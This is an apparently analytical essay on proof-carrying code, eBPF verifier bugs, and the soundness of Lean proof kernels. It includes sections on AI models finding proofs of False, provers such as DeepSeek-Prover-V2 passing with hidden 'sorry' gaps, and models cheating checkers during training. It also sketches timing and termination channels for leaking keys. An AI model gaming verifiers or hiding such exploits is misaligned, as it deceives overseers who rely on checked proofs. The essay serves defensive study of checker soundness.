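Lyu and colleagues wrote a specification of what each eBPF instruction requires, and their fuzzer Veritas compares the verifier's decisions with it. In three months of intermittent running, Veritas found 15 bugs. Three made the verifier accept unsafe programs, nine made it reject safe ones, and one made it allow pointless operations on private memory. The other two were errors in the verifier's own handling of memory and undefined behaviour.

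An earlier tool, SEV, compares the verifier's recorded ranges with the values that appear at run time. Lyu and colleagues report that SEV's developers claimed 15 bugs, 12 of which let unsafe programs through, though Lyu and colleagues could trace only 11 of the 15. Sun and Su report in *Validating the eBPF Verifier via State Embedding* (2024) that two of the bugs could give an ordinary user full privileges. *Finding correctness bugs in eBPF verifier* (2024) presents BVF, which found 11 vulnerabilities in eBPF, six of them critical correctness bugs in the verifier. Lyu and colleagues could identify two verifier bugs found by the fuzzer Buzzer and one found by another fuzzer, BRF. When they gave both fuzzers the exact programs that expose the bugs Veritas found, neither fuzzer detected a problem.

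Huang, Sampson and colleagues report in *SoK* that Syzbot, an automated service that continuously fuzzes the kernel, had reported 325 memory errors in the eBPF subsystem since 2016, 169 of them from 2023 or later. Heavier testing may explain some of the increase, but the verifier has also grown to more than 22,000 lines, 11 times its original length. Huang and colleagues blame the verifier for letting the offending programs through, although some of the faults are in kernel functions that the programs call.

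Proof can give stronger assurance than testing for the parts of the verifier it covers. The tool Agni has proved the verifier's range tracking sound for versions of Linux up to 7.1-rc1. However, the verifier keeps several descriptions of each register's value, and those proofs assumed that at least one actual value fits them all. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) found that this assumption did not always hold.

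On a branch that can never run, the verifier's descriptions of a register's range can contradict each other. Suppose one description gives the range as 0 to 15 and another shows that the value is exactly 15. An older verifier that followed the branch "if the register is at most 10" narrowed the first range to 0 to 10, then raised its lower limit to 15 to match the other description. This left a range with a minimum of 15 and a maximum of 10. The verifier discarded that range and went on analysing code that could never execute, which sometimes led it to reject the whole program. This error let no unsafe program run, but in one incident it made the kernel reject valid networking programs after a reboot, which cut off a whole cluster of servers.

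### Moving the proof search out of the kernel

BCF, the system with the faulty multiplication rule, is designed to reduce false rejections without making the verifier much more complicated. In an example from Cai and colleagues, a program writes u bytes at the start of an 800-byte buffer, then at most 800 − u bytes directly after them, so it can never write past the end. The verifier records that u and 800 − u each lie between 0 and 800, but not that the two are related. It therefore adds the upper limits, gets 1,600 and rejects the program.

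With BCF, the verifier instead records the condition under which the access would be unsafe. A solver outside the kernel proves that the condition can't occur, and the kernel checks the proof. Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, the message that proposed BCF to the kernel developers, reports that 403 of 512 previously rejected programs passed. Because the kernel checks the proof, it doesn't have to trust the solver, which has more than 500,000 lines of code. The proof checker has about 5,000 lines and 50 rules.

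This divides the labour as Necula and Lee do, but here the division adds to the trusted computing base. The kernel now depends on the new proof checker as well as the old verifier, which must also write the condition correctly. Sun argues that the checker is easy to maintain because its rules are independent, so a developer can understand or add one without considering the others. That is a fair point about maintenance, but soundness depends on every rule, because one false rule among the 50 is enough to prove anything.

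Sun tested the checker on real proofs of up to 8.4 megabytes, and his tools reported no memory errors. A year later, Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the checker while writing a formal version of it. One bug made it accept a kind of step without checking it, and the others were six unsound rules, four missing checks and two memory errors. When Cai's team tried forged certificates on a kernel with BCF's patches, the kernel accepted them.

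Tests on correct proofs are not enough to reveal an error like the unchecked step. On the files from BCF's own evaluation, 7.2 per cent of the proof steps went unchecked, but the solver had produced those proofs correctly, so accepting the steps gave the right answer every time.

### When the model differs from the machine

A proof is about a model of a machine, but the consumer runs the program on a real one. Some differences between the two are harmless. For example, Appel and Felten's model can omit rare instructions. A program that uses them then has no proof, but any program with a proof is still safe. They require that whenever the model takes a step, the real machine takes the same step and no other. A mismatch is dangerous when the hardware produces a different result from the one in the model.

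The eBPF verifier checks bytecode, which a just-in-time compiler then translates into the machine code that the processor runs. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (2026) cites earlier work that found subtle errors in these compilers, specific to particular types of processor. If the compiler mistranslates an instruction, the machine code may be unsafe even though the verifier was right to accept the bytecode. Proof-carrying designs don't solve this problem by themselves. *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) describes a prototype in which the certificate supplies the facts about loops and pointers that the verifier now has to discover, but it lists the relationship between the checked bytecode and the translated code as a topic still to be discussed.

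The description of the host can be wrong too, which is how safe Rust code can break memory safety by writing to /proc/self/mem.

*The Weird Machines in Proof-Carrying Code* (Vanegue, 2014) gives the most general account of how an attacker might use such gaps. Vanegue uses "weird machine" to mean computation that a program performs but its specification doesn't cover. He looks for openings in the policy, the memory model, the simplified machine and the logic. One of his examples is CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Its memory model did not support bit fields of arbitrary length, so it could not represent a conversion between a 31-bit field and a 32-bit integer. A proof that relies on the model therefore can't account for what a program does when it makes that conversion.

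Vanegue's paper is an analysis and doesn't demonstrate an attack on a working system. Some of what he counts as weaknesses involves no error. He calls two programs "proof-aliased" if each satisfies the safety condition exactly when the other does, and he describes an ideal system in which each proof fits only one program. The two versions of the sync program are proof-aliased under memory safety. The ideal system would distinguish them, but Vanegue notes that it would also require different proofs for any two programs that behave identically, such as a program and its optimised version. He recommends combining proofs with cryptographic signatures, which would expose an intruder's substitution but not a harmful program signed by its own author.

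### Escape hatches

Checkers accept some things on trust because checking them would be too hard or would exclude useful programs. Rust's unsafe blocks are the most familiar case. Less visibly, the eBPF verifier lets privileged tracing programs read parts of the stack that they never wrote to, which may contain data left over from earlier work. This seems a reasonable concession because these programs are allowed to see kernel data anyway.

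The verifier should make this exception only for privileged programs, but Veritas found a bug that applied part of it to unprivileged ones. If such a program wrote one byte to an eight-byte slot, the verifier treated the other seven bytes as ordinary numbers, although they could hold part of a kernel address. The program could then pass the address to its user. Linux keeps such addresses secret to make other attacks harder.

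Even legitimate programs can do harm by accident. *Heimdall* (2026) describes a system that uses an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, to translate existing eBPF programs into Rust. The system found nine bugs in real programs that the verifier had accepted, and their developers have acknowledged and fixed eight of them. In the worst, a program copied a fixed number of bytes for every filename, however short, and so leaked about 4 kilobytes of neighbouring kernel memory each time. The verifier could confirm that the destination was large enough but could not determine where the name ended.

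Helper functions are the largest gap in the verifier's checks. The verifier doesn't check a helper's code, and it relies on the declaration of the helper's arguments being correct. Huang and colleagues describe a flaw from 2021 in two helpers that take a pointer to a block of memory. Their declarations gave no size for the block, so the verifier skipped the bounds check instead of rejecting the program. A program could then pass a pointer beyond the end of its block and corrupt the kernel.

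Better tools on the producer's side don't close this gap. *BeePL* (2025), which describes a language and verified compiler for eBPF, counts every helper as part of the trusted computing base. Some researchers have proposed replacing the verifier with the Rust compiler, but this would also move trust rather than remove it. *SafeBPF* (2024) objects that Rust has vulnerabilities and that a third party outside the kernel would decide which programs are safe.

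### Proving the rules themselves

Foundational proof-carrying code addresses the problem of unsound rules. In the original scheme, the consumer takes the safety rules as axioms and trusts whoever wrote them. In the foundational version, every term in the rules is defined in a small general-purpose logic, and each rule is proved as a theorem. Appel and Felten use Church's higher-order logic, which long predates proof-carrying code and which logicians have proved sound. If that logic is consistent, theorems proved in it can't contradict one another.

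To define "readable", they imagine that the processor has an extra register, number 71, that no program can see. Address x is readable if bit x of that register is 1, and malloc sets the corresponding bits when it allocates a block. The usual rule for malloc follows from these definitions, which also remove the paradox in Special J's policy. At the start, register 71 has fewer than 30 bits set, so a program that exits immediately breaks the rule and has no proof.

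A policy can be consistent and still be wrong. A mistake in the definition of malloc could make a successful call impossible in the model, and then no program that used malloc could ever have a proof. As a safeguard, Appel and Felten write a small working version of the function. Two words in memory hold the lower and upper limits of the readable area. A request for n words raises the upper limit by n and returns its old value. Proving the malloc rule for this version shows that at least one real piece of code satisfies it. The host's actual malloc will be more complicated, and unless someone verifies that too, the consumer has to trust it.

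A checker can accept a false certificate because one of its rules is wrong or because its code applies a correct rule wrongly. Cai and colleagues' own checker, Keel, addresses both problems. They proved each of its rules in Lean, a proof assistant, and discovered the error in the multiplication rule when its proof failed. They then proved that the C code that runs in the kernel does what the Lean version does, never misuses memory and finishes in time proportional to the size of its input. Keel rejects the forged certificates. It gave the same verdict as BCF on all 1,588 compiled eBPF programs tested, so the stricter rules did not block any legitimate program among them, and it checked certificates inside the kernel 1.3 times as fast as BCF.

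Connecting the C code to the Lean version took 52,398 lines of proof, and proving the limits on time and memory took another 12,863, all to replace a checker of about 5,000 lines. Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 4 Argon helped write the proofs and the checker, and also carried out the audit that compared BCF's code with the specification. Cai and colleagues don't ask anyone to trust the AI systems for this, because Lean checks every proof, as a consumer would check a certificate from an unknown producer.

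A consumer of Keel still has to trust several things. The eBPF verifier must generate the right condition for the solver to refute. The definitions of fixed-width arithmetic, the C language and the kernel's own functions must match how these actually behave. The program that prints the C code and the compiler that turns it into machine code must both be correct. Lean must also be sound, and AI systems have found errors in both Lean and Rocq, another proof assistant.

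## AI systems that find and exploit errors in proof checkers

A hostile producer needs only one false certificate that the checker accepts, and an AI system can try far more certificates than a person can. The consumer can't count the attempts, because the producer can run a copy of the checker on its own machines and send only the certificate that passes.

Most of the evidence about such searches comes from proof assistants, programs that people, and now AI systems, use to write formal proofs. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes an AI system that translated zlib, a compression library, into Lean and proved the result correct. In a proof assistant, a small core called the *proof kernel* (unrelated to the Linux kernel) makes the final check of whether a proof is valid. People who test a proof kernel look for a proof of False, a statement that is false by definition. A kernel that accepts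 one will accept a proof of any statement, because anything follows from a contradiction.

### Why more attempts change the risk

Suppose each attempt gives a true proof with probability s, and a false proof that the checker nevertheless accepts with probability f. In the long run, the share of accepted proofs that are false is

f / (s + f)

Suppose, for illustration, that f is one in a million. If the claim is true and fairly easy to prove, so that s is one in five, about five in a million accepted proofs are false. If the claim is true but so hard to prove that s is also one in a million, half of the accepted proofs are false. If the claim has no proof, s is zero and every accepted proof is false, however rarely the checker makes a mistake.

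A harmful program that needs a false certificate is in this last position. The version of the sync program that overwrites the host's list of permitted folders isn't memory-safe, so no true proof exists, and any single attempt at a false one will almost certainly fail. But the chance that the checker accepts at least one of n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With the same invented f, the probability is 0.1 per cent after a thousand attempts, about 63 per cent after a million and more than 99 per cent after five million, but nobody writes even a million proofs by hand.

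Real attempts are not independent, so the formula's result can be too high or too low. If the system can't find any error in the checker, f is zero and no number of attempts will succeed. But a system that learns from its failures can raise f, and it can reuse any error it finds. A consumer can't estimate f from honest proofs because they rarely use the faulty part of the checker.

### Deliberate searches for a proof of False

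In March 2026 Stérin had Claude Opus 4.6 search for proofs of False in Rocq and in three proof kernels for Lean. The model found seven in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. It found two in nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, and one in lean4lean, another independent kernel. Carneiro explains in *Lean4Lean* that he wrote this kernel in Lean itself so that he could state and prove its properties. It runs 20 to 50 per cent slower than the official kernel, which is written in C++, and can check the whole of Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics.

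Stérin cautions that the model had better expert hints for some systems than for others. Some of the difference between these counts may therefore come from the hints rather than the code, so the counts don't rank the systems by safety.

On 22 July, the Lean project released a fix for a soundness bug in its official kernel that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-72711*, an entry in a catalogue of software vulnerabilities, attributes the bug to a missing check on opaque declarations, which are definitions whose contents Lean hides from later proofs. The kernel did not check that the hidden contents were complete, so it could accept an unfinished expression as a proof of False.

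That bug gave attackers little new capability. A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean processes the file, and only such a program, running in the same process as the kernel, could exploit the bug. According to the release notes, a malicious program in that position already has more direct ways to make Lean accept a bad proof.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Three days later Ramana Kumar published a more serious case. The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by three and add one when it is odd. Nobody has proved it, but Kumar's Lean file, which he produced with AI assistance, appeared to disprove it. Both Lean's official kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda accepted the file.

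skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes at length from a postmortem in which Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explained the bug's cause. The official kernel mishandled inductive types, which users define by listing the ways to build their values. A tree, for instance, might consist of a label and a list of smaller trees, so the new type appears inside another type, the list. The kernel handles such nesting by generating a simpler auxiliary type.

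Some types have a phantom parameter, one that none of their fields mentions. When the kernel generated the auxiliary type, it dropped whatever the user had supplied for that parameter without ever checking it. An ill-typed expression there could make the kernel accept a proof of False. Lean's front end, which translates source code into the form the kernel checks, would have caught the expression, so the disproof used a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel.

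Nanoda did check the expression, but older versions had an unrelated bug. They failed to verify the type name in a projection, an expression that takes one field out of a structure. Old nanoda would therefore accept the expression in Kumar's file that the official kernel never inspected. Neither error alone would have gotten the proof past both checkers.

Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda error, and nanoda's developer had fixed it a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, suggested instead that models strong enough to find this bug had only just become available. Both explanations are guesses, but if Breitner's is right, more such bugs were about to surface.

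The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* lists fixes for five soundness bugs, including the two from July, along with one possible soundness issue and several extra safeguards. Its *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* reports that AI adversarial testing found three soundness issues, which the developers have fixed. One change in the reference's *Lean 4.34.0-rc2 (2026-08-21)* again concerns inductive types. The kernel now rejects a definition in which the new type appears with the wrong parameters, even if a later simplification would have removed that part before the kernel's other checks reached it.

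*A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published in September by the security company Trail of Bits, describes another way to derive a contradiction in Lean. The company's researchers were using GPT-5.6 to test a new code-review skill when they found a fault in a function that extracts part of a text. If a program calls it to extract one byte at an extremely high position, the function's logical definition gives empty text, but the compiled version returns the entire original. Lean's native_decide proof method runs compiled code and accepts the result, so a user can combine the two results to prove that some empty text isn't empty. From that contradiction, the user can prove any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

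The fault was a mismatch between a model and the machine that runs the program, not a bug in the proof kernel. A proof that uses native_decide includes an extra axiom, which assumes that the compiled code gave the right answer, and Lean will list that axiom if the user asks which ones a theorem depends on. But Lean's editor put its usual blue check marks beside the false proof. According to the Lean Language Reference, these marks mean that the kernel has accepted a proof from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. They don't show whether all of those axioms are trustworthy.

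### Systems that drift into loopholes

The people who found these faults were looking for them, or at least recognised and reported them. An AI system can also come to rely on a checker's error without anybody intending it. If its developers reward it for proofs that the checker accepts, a false proof that passes gets the same reward as a true one.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a proving system from the Chinese company DeepSeek, produced false proofs that passed by exploiting a bug in Lean 4.9.0, which had come out in July 2024. Wang Jingting noticed the problem in April 2025 in some of the proofs published with the system, as Niels Voss recounts in Rute's *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (2025), a discussion among Lean users. Lean's `apply?` command looks for a way to complete a proof. When it failed, it sometimes filled the gap with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof,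 and gave no warning. Listing the axioms would have exposed the gap, so the proofs could have passed only a check that didn't list them. Voss doesn't say how many proofs were affected, or whether the system learned the trick in training or came upon it by accident.

Languages for verified programs usually have a simpler loophole, the `assume` statement, which makes the checker treat a condition as true without proof. A programmer might use one to postpone proving a difficult step. Once a program assumes something false, it satisfies any specification from that point on. Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck's *AlphaVerus* (2024) describes a system that translates programs into verified Rust and reuses its successes as examples for later attempts. If the verifier accepts a program that exploits a loophole, the system can reuse that program as an example and produce more like it. AlphaVerus therefore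 has a filtering stage, separate from the verifier, to remove programs and specifications that pass for the wrong reasons.

The earlier formula applies directly to training. Suppose one exercise in fifty contains a misprint that makes its statement false. On those exercises s is zero, so the system can earn a reward only by exploiting an error in the checker. Developers could include statements they know to be false and stop the training run whenever the checker accepts a proof of one.

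It can be hard for outsiders to tell how a soundness bug was found. OpenAI has reported several to Lean's developers. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, an essay written as a bet between two authors, Max and Thomas, Max writes that it is unclear whether OpenAI found them all deliberately or discovered some because its models were cheating during training. The difference matters to other users because someone hunting for bugs reports them, while a system that has learned to exploit a bug may keep doing so.

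### Isolating the checker

Lean was not designed for hostile proofs. Max and Thomas describe how a file can change the meaning of Lean's own commands, so that Lean processes an apparent theorem in the source as something else. A file can also run a program that writes to the disk and could tamper with the user's copy of Lean. Voss lists several exploits that predate the recent AI finds. In 2023, for example, Jannis Limperg wrote a program that produced a proof of False, and Lean's list of axioms showed nothing unusual.

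Comparator, a tool that the organisation behind Lean introduced in 2025, keeps the producer's programs out of the process in which the kernel checks the proof. The consumer writes the theorem in a trusted file and leaves the proof blank. Comparator processes the producer's untrusted file in a sandbox and exports the resulting definitions and proofs as plain data, with no program for the consumer to run. It then confirms that the exported theorem matches the trusted one and has the kernel check the proof.

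Three of the five soundness bugs that the developers fixed in August did not affect people who used comparator. The other two still affected them after the proof was exported, because the errors were in how the kernel judged the proof itself. These were the Collatz bug and a mistake in recognising which types may turn out to be propositions. Users who also ran an up-to-date external checker such as nanoda were protected from both.

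The sandbox must also work. Thomas would like comparator to use a formally verified one, so that a malicious file could not escape while Lean was processing it. The consumer must also state the right theorem. OpenAI's claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the flow of fluids, passed Lean's checks, but mathematicians still disagree about whether it answers the original question, according to Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*.

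### How independent are independent checkers?

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual argument for running several proof kernels, which is that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. The stakes are now high. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis he had found with Claude. The proof is roughly 17 million lines of Lean code, too many for anyone to read. The next day, Lean's developers said they had run it through the checker and had "full confidence" in it.

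The argument is sound for honest mistakes. Suppose each of two kernels wrongly accepts one false proof in a million (again an invented rate). If their errors are independent, both accept one in a trillion. If one in a hundred of the false proofs that pass one kernel also pass the other, both accept one in a hundred million, which is 10,000 times as many.

An attacker can do much better than either figure suggests by searching for an error in each kernel separately, then writing a single proof that exploits both, as in the Collatz file. At the invented rate, that takes about a million attempts per kernel, or two million in total, instead of a trillion. The two errors don't have to be related, so writing the kernels independently does not prevent this. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* acknowledges the problem and advises anyone who may face malicious proofs to update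 nanoda as well as Lean. A second kernel still helps, because the attacker has to find an error in it and fit both exploits into one proof, but it roughly doubles the search work rather than multiplying it by a million.

Kernels can also share an error. Lean4lean had the Collatz bug because its code for inductive types is a port of the official kernel's. Even people who write their own code may have trouble in the same places. Inductive types are complicated, and Thomas notes that they are one of the last parts of lean4lean whose formal proofs are unfinished. He also complains that Lean's type theory has no complete written specification and so amounts to "whatever the kernel accepts". A developer who settles difficult cases by imitating the official kernel will copy its mistakes.

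In late November 2026, the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests checkers for Lean, had 36 entries, some of them variants of one another, and 97 invalid proofs that every checker should reject. Nanoda, lean4lean and the official kernel rejected all 97. Nine entries accepted at least one, and six of them accepted the same invalid proof, which concerns nested types. The six include two pairs of variants, so they probably represent about four separate projects, but that is still far more overlap than independent errors would produce.

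The Arena also has a test for the kind of error behind the Collatz disproof, described in Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"*. Only one kernel in the Arena still accepts it. Because the tests are public and developers fix their kernels until they pass, a perfect score shows only that a kernel no longer has the errors in the collection, and an attacker would look for a new one.

A formal proof that a kernel is correct would be better than any number of tests. Carneiro is working towards one for lean4lean, and *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that this work has already exposed a soundness bug, now fixed. Candle, another proof checker, already has such a proof. Kumar co-authored Candle, and his company uses it. Max says that Kumar published the Collatz disproof partly to publicise the company. Breitner is instead working on translating Lean's inductive types into simpler ones that a smaller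 verified kernel could check. The official kernel would then no longer need to be right about the most difficult part of the language.

### Does the design cope?

De Moura argues that Lean's design held up. The Collatz bug was a mistake in the code, not in the underlying logic. He thinks independent checking still works because the false proof needed two distinct bugs in two implementations, and current versions of both reject it. Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of False and reported the bug on 28 July. De Moura's team had a fix ready one hour after the report. In the September case, Trail of Bits reported a memory-safety fault in the text function. One of Lean's developers proposed a fix about 90 minutes later, and the team adopted it within about three hours. The remaining disagreement between the definition and the compiled code took five days to fix.

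De Moura is right about the logic, and the repairs were impressively fast. But repair time is measured from the report, and an error can be exploited before anyone reports it. The fault in the text function affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Someone who had found it earlier and not reported it could have used it against any consumer who allowed native_decide. De Moura's defence of independent checking also depends on consumers keeping their checkers up to date. A consumer who ran both kernels in late July, with a copy of nanoda only a week old, would have accepted a disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

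Lean can export proofs, so after developers fix a soundness bug in the checker, anyone can recheck old proofs and mathematicians can withdraw any that fail. Recovery is harder for someone who runs certified programs, because a program admitted on a false certificate may already have done damage.

Max and Thomas have bet $256 on how long a false proof could fool experts. Max wins if, within a year, somebody publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers examine and discuss it, and they take at least 48 hours to discover that it is wrong. He expects this because developers have strong reasons to train models on Lean, and models trained this way tend to cheat. Thomas also expects more soundness bugs, but thinks experts would catch the cheating sooner. They can load the exported data into a fresh copy of Lean and inspect it in many different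 ways, at least one of which tends to expose a hack. For example, Lean immediately rejects the faulty definition in the Collatz file when someone writes it as ordinary source code.

The Collatz case supports Thomas so far, since everyone who reviewed the file, including Claude, could find the cheat. But that file was small, and a claimed disproof of a famous conjecture attracts reviewers. Thomas concedes that a small exploit inside a very large proof would be a "completely different story". Ordinary software attracts even less attention. If a host runs a backup program as soon as the checker accepts its certificate, no expert examines the proof first, and the harmful sync program can upload Ana's private key in much less than 48 hours.

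## How information-flow policies work and what they catch

Even a checker with no errors would accept the sync program that uploads Ana's private key if its policy did not distinguish the key from her notes. An information-flow policy makes that distinction. The consumer labels each input by how secret it is and each output by who can observe it, and the policy forbids secret inputs from affecting outputs that unauthorized people can observe. Unlike a permission list, it also covers what the program does with data between reading and sending it.

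### Noninterference

The standard information-flow policy is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in 1982. The simplest version has two levels, L (low) for data that outsiders may see and H (high) for secrets. In Volpano and Smith's *A Type-Based Approach to Program Security*, noninterference means that changing only the inputs above a given level can never change an output at that level.

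To state this formally, let μ and ν be two possible memories, and write μ =ᴸ ν if they hold the same values in every L variable. A program c satisfies noninterference if, for all μ and ν,

if μ =ᴸ ν, and c turns μ into μ′ and ν into ν′, then μ′ =ᴸ ν′

Two runs of the program can start with different secrets, but if their public inputs agree, their public outputs must agree too. An observer therefore can't work out from the outputs which secret the program had.

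The definition compares two runs because one run can't reveal a leak. Suppose one program always sends 0 and another sends the last bit of Ana's key. If that bit is 0, both programs send 0, so a monitor that observes only this run must give them the same verdict, although only the first satisfies noninterference.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) calls such a policy a hyperproperty because it applies to the whole set of a program's possible runs, rather than to each run separately. The paper contrasts it with a rule that a program may not write to the network after reading a file. A single run can break that rule, and a monitor can stop the program at the forbidden write. But the honest sync program sends after it reads, so the rule would stop the backup too.

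Ordinary proof methods still work for noninterference, with one extra step. In self-composition, which Clarkson and Schneider describe, the producer joins the program to a copy of itself with every variable renamed, so that x becomes x′. The producer then proves that if every L variable l equals l′ at the start, it also does at the end, whatever the secrets are. One run of the doubled program contains two runs of the original, so the producer can use the same kind of invariant as in a proof of memory safety.

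Noninterference can be more fragile than memory safety. If a model allows every behaviour of a program and some others, proving the model memory-safe proves the program memory-safe too. The same reasoning can fail for noninterference. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so it satisfies a policy that the possible outputs must not depend on secrets. A program that always outputs the secret bit does only what the system allows, but it violates the policy because its output depends on the secret.

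### Typing rules for secrecy

A type system can establish noninterference without self-composition. Volpano, Smith and Irvine (1996), in *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis*, turned an earlier analysis by Denning into typing rules and proved that every well-typed program in a small language satisfies noninterference. These are their rules for assignment and branching, where τ is a level:

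```
x : τ var     e : τ
-------------------
x := e : τ cmd

e : τ     c : τ cmd     c′ : τ cmd
----------------------------------
if e then c else c′ : τ cmd
```

If the conditions above a line hold, the checker may conclude what is below it. A variable of type τ var may hold information up to level τ. A command of type τ cmd assigns only to variables at level τ or higher.

The checker can raise an expression from L to H, because a secret variable can safely hold public data. It can also lower a command from H cmd to L cmd, because a command that changes only H variables changes none below L. It cannot lower an expression from H to L or raise a command from L cmd to H cmd.

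The first rule prevents direct copying. If secret is an H variable and public is an L variable, the checker rejects public := secret because it can't lower secret to L. The second rule prevents implicit flows, which pass information through the choice of branch:

```
public := 0
if secret = 1:
    public := 1
```

If secret is 0 or 1, this program copies it into public without assigning one to the other. The condition is H, so the branch would have to be an H command. But the branch assigns to an L variable, so the checker rejects the program.

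*Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* gives a version that copies the last bit of a larger number, and a program could do the same for every bit of a key. Another of its examples starts with an array of zeros, writes a 1 at the position given by the secret, and then searches for the 1. The program never stores the secret in the array, but the position of the 1 reveals it. Typing rules for arrays therefore have to account for the secrecy of positions as well as contents.

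### Labelling the sync program

For the sync program, let L mean data that the backup server may receive and H mean data that it may not. Ana's notes are L and her private key is H. `read_file` returns data at the level of the file it reads. For `send`, the consumer can use the output rule that *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit* (Askarov, Hunt and colleagues, 2008) added to the system of Volpano and colleagues. Under this rule, the data sent must be L, and the call must not be inside a branch or loop that depends on H data.

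In the honest version, `data` comes from the notes, so both `data` and the test on its length are L, and the checker accepts the call to `send`. In the harmful version, `data` comes from the key and is H, so the checker rejects the call. The checker would reject the program even if it sent "hello" instead of the key, because the message would still reveal whether the key file was empty.

The substitution that ordinary typing rules allowed fails here because the notes and the key now have different types. If a program chose the path at run time, the checker would have to assume the highest level of any file the path could lead to.

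The version that uploads Ana's notes to its author's account still passes. The notes are L, and the server may receive L data. The author's login token is a constant in the code, and Volpano and colleagues let constants have any level, so the token can be L too. No secret reaches the server, so the program satisfies noninterference. The check misses this upload because the two levels treat the server as a single recipient, although it has many customers.

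The consumer can solve this by labelling destinations too. In Ernst and colleagues' type system, a value's type lists the sources that may have influenced it and the destinations it may reach. If a program combines two values, the result has all the sources of both but only the destinations they share. If the consumer allowed Ana's notes to go only to her own account and her key to go nowhere, a file combining the two would have no permitted destination.

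For this to work, the checker must determine which account each call to send will use, which it can't do from a plain-text token. The host could instead require an Account value that only the host can create, just as a program can't make its own file descriptor. The author's token would then have the wrong type.

### Integrity labels and sabotage

Labels can also show whether data is trustworthy. Integrity labels use T for trusted and U for untrusted, with T ≤ U, meaning that trusted data may go anywhere untrusted data may go, but not the reverse. Volpano and colleagues use the same typing rules as for secrecy, with T in place of L and U in place of H. Their theorem guarantees that untrusted inputs can't affect trusted results.

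Suppose the sync program deletes notes after uploading them, and the host requires every deletion to depend only on trusted data. A careless programmer might take the path of the file to delete from the backup server's reply, which would let anyone who controls the server delete any note. The checker rejects this program because the path is U. It also rejects a program that deletes a fixed file whenever the reply contains a certain word, because the deletion is in a branch that depends on U data.

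Integrity labels therefore protect a vulnerable program from outsiders. They also stop a harmful program's author from using untrusted messages to trigger a deletion after Ana has installed the program. But the author can write the damage into the program in advance. A program that deletes Ana's notes on 1 June needs only the host's clock, which is trusted, and a date and path written in the code, which count as trusted because constants can have any level. A program that changes digits in her notes needs only the notes and the constant 1.

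The consumer could try labelling every constant in the producer's code as U, but the producer can make new constants from trusted data. In Volpano and colleagues' language, a true comparison has the value 1, so if x is trusted, the expression x = x is a trusted 1. Adding enough of these gives any positive whole number, including a criminal's public key. Noninterference doesn't prevent this because it limits the effect of a program's inputs, and the producer's choices are part of the program. They are the same in both of the runs that the definition compares.

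### Declassification

Strict noninterference also rules out many legitimate programs. A login screen has to show whether a password is correct, and the answer depends on the stored password. Ana may want to include an encrypted copy of her private key in her backup, but different keys give different encrypted copies, so the checker would reject the upload.

Programs like these need *declassification*, a deliberate, marked release of information that the flow policy would otherwise forbid. *A Certified Lightweight Non-interference Java Bytecode Verifier* (Barthe, Pichardie and Rezk, 2007) reports that most case studies in Jif, an extension of Java with flow labels, use declassification heavily.

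Declassification weakens the guarantee. Volpano and colleagues considered a similar integrity operation that relabels untrusted data as trusted. They found that adding it to their language would invalidate their theorem and make it hard to say what the analysis still guaranteed.

If the producer is untrusted, the consumer has to control these releases, because a producer who could freely declassify the private key could send it anywhere. Ernst and colleagues' checker warns at every declassification, and a person must approve each one. A host could also offer a few fixed releases, such as a function that encrypts data with Ana's key and labels the result L. Even a narrow release can reveal a secret if a program can repeat it. For example, a program that is allowed to reveal whether a guess matches Ana's four-digit PIN can try all 10,000 possibilities.

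### Leaks through hanging and delay

The theorem that Volpano and colleagues proved covers only runs that finish. Askarov and colleagues show how much a program can leak by hanging:

```
for i = 0 to maximum:
    send(server, i)
    if i = secret:
        loop forever
```

The last number to arrive is the secret. The typing rules accept the program because the outer loop doesn't depend on the secret, and the branch that does depend on it neither sends nor assigns anything. Three existing tools, Jif, FlowCaml and the SPARK Examiner, accepted programs of this kind. A program that produces output only at the end can leak at most one bit by finishing or not finishing. Researchers had often claimed that this limit applied to programs in general, but a program that sends messages along the way can leak more.

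Askarov and colleagues also proved that an attacker using this channel can do essentially no better than try every value in turn. If the secret is a random N-bit number, observing t outputs raises the attacker's chance of guessing it by at most t/2ᴺ. In their experiment, a 32-bit secret leaked in under 6 seconds. They estimated that a credit card number would take about 18½ days to leak, and considered the attack infeasible for keys of 128 bits or more.

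The proof covers only a single run, and Ana's backup runs every day, so the proof does not show that her 256-bit key is safe. A harmful program could use the date to select one of the key's 32 bytes, finish the day's backup, then count up to that byte's value, sending a message at each step, and hang. Someone who could count the messages would have the whole key after 32 days, and the program would send at most 256 extra messages a day.

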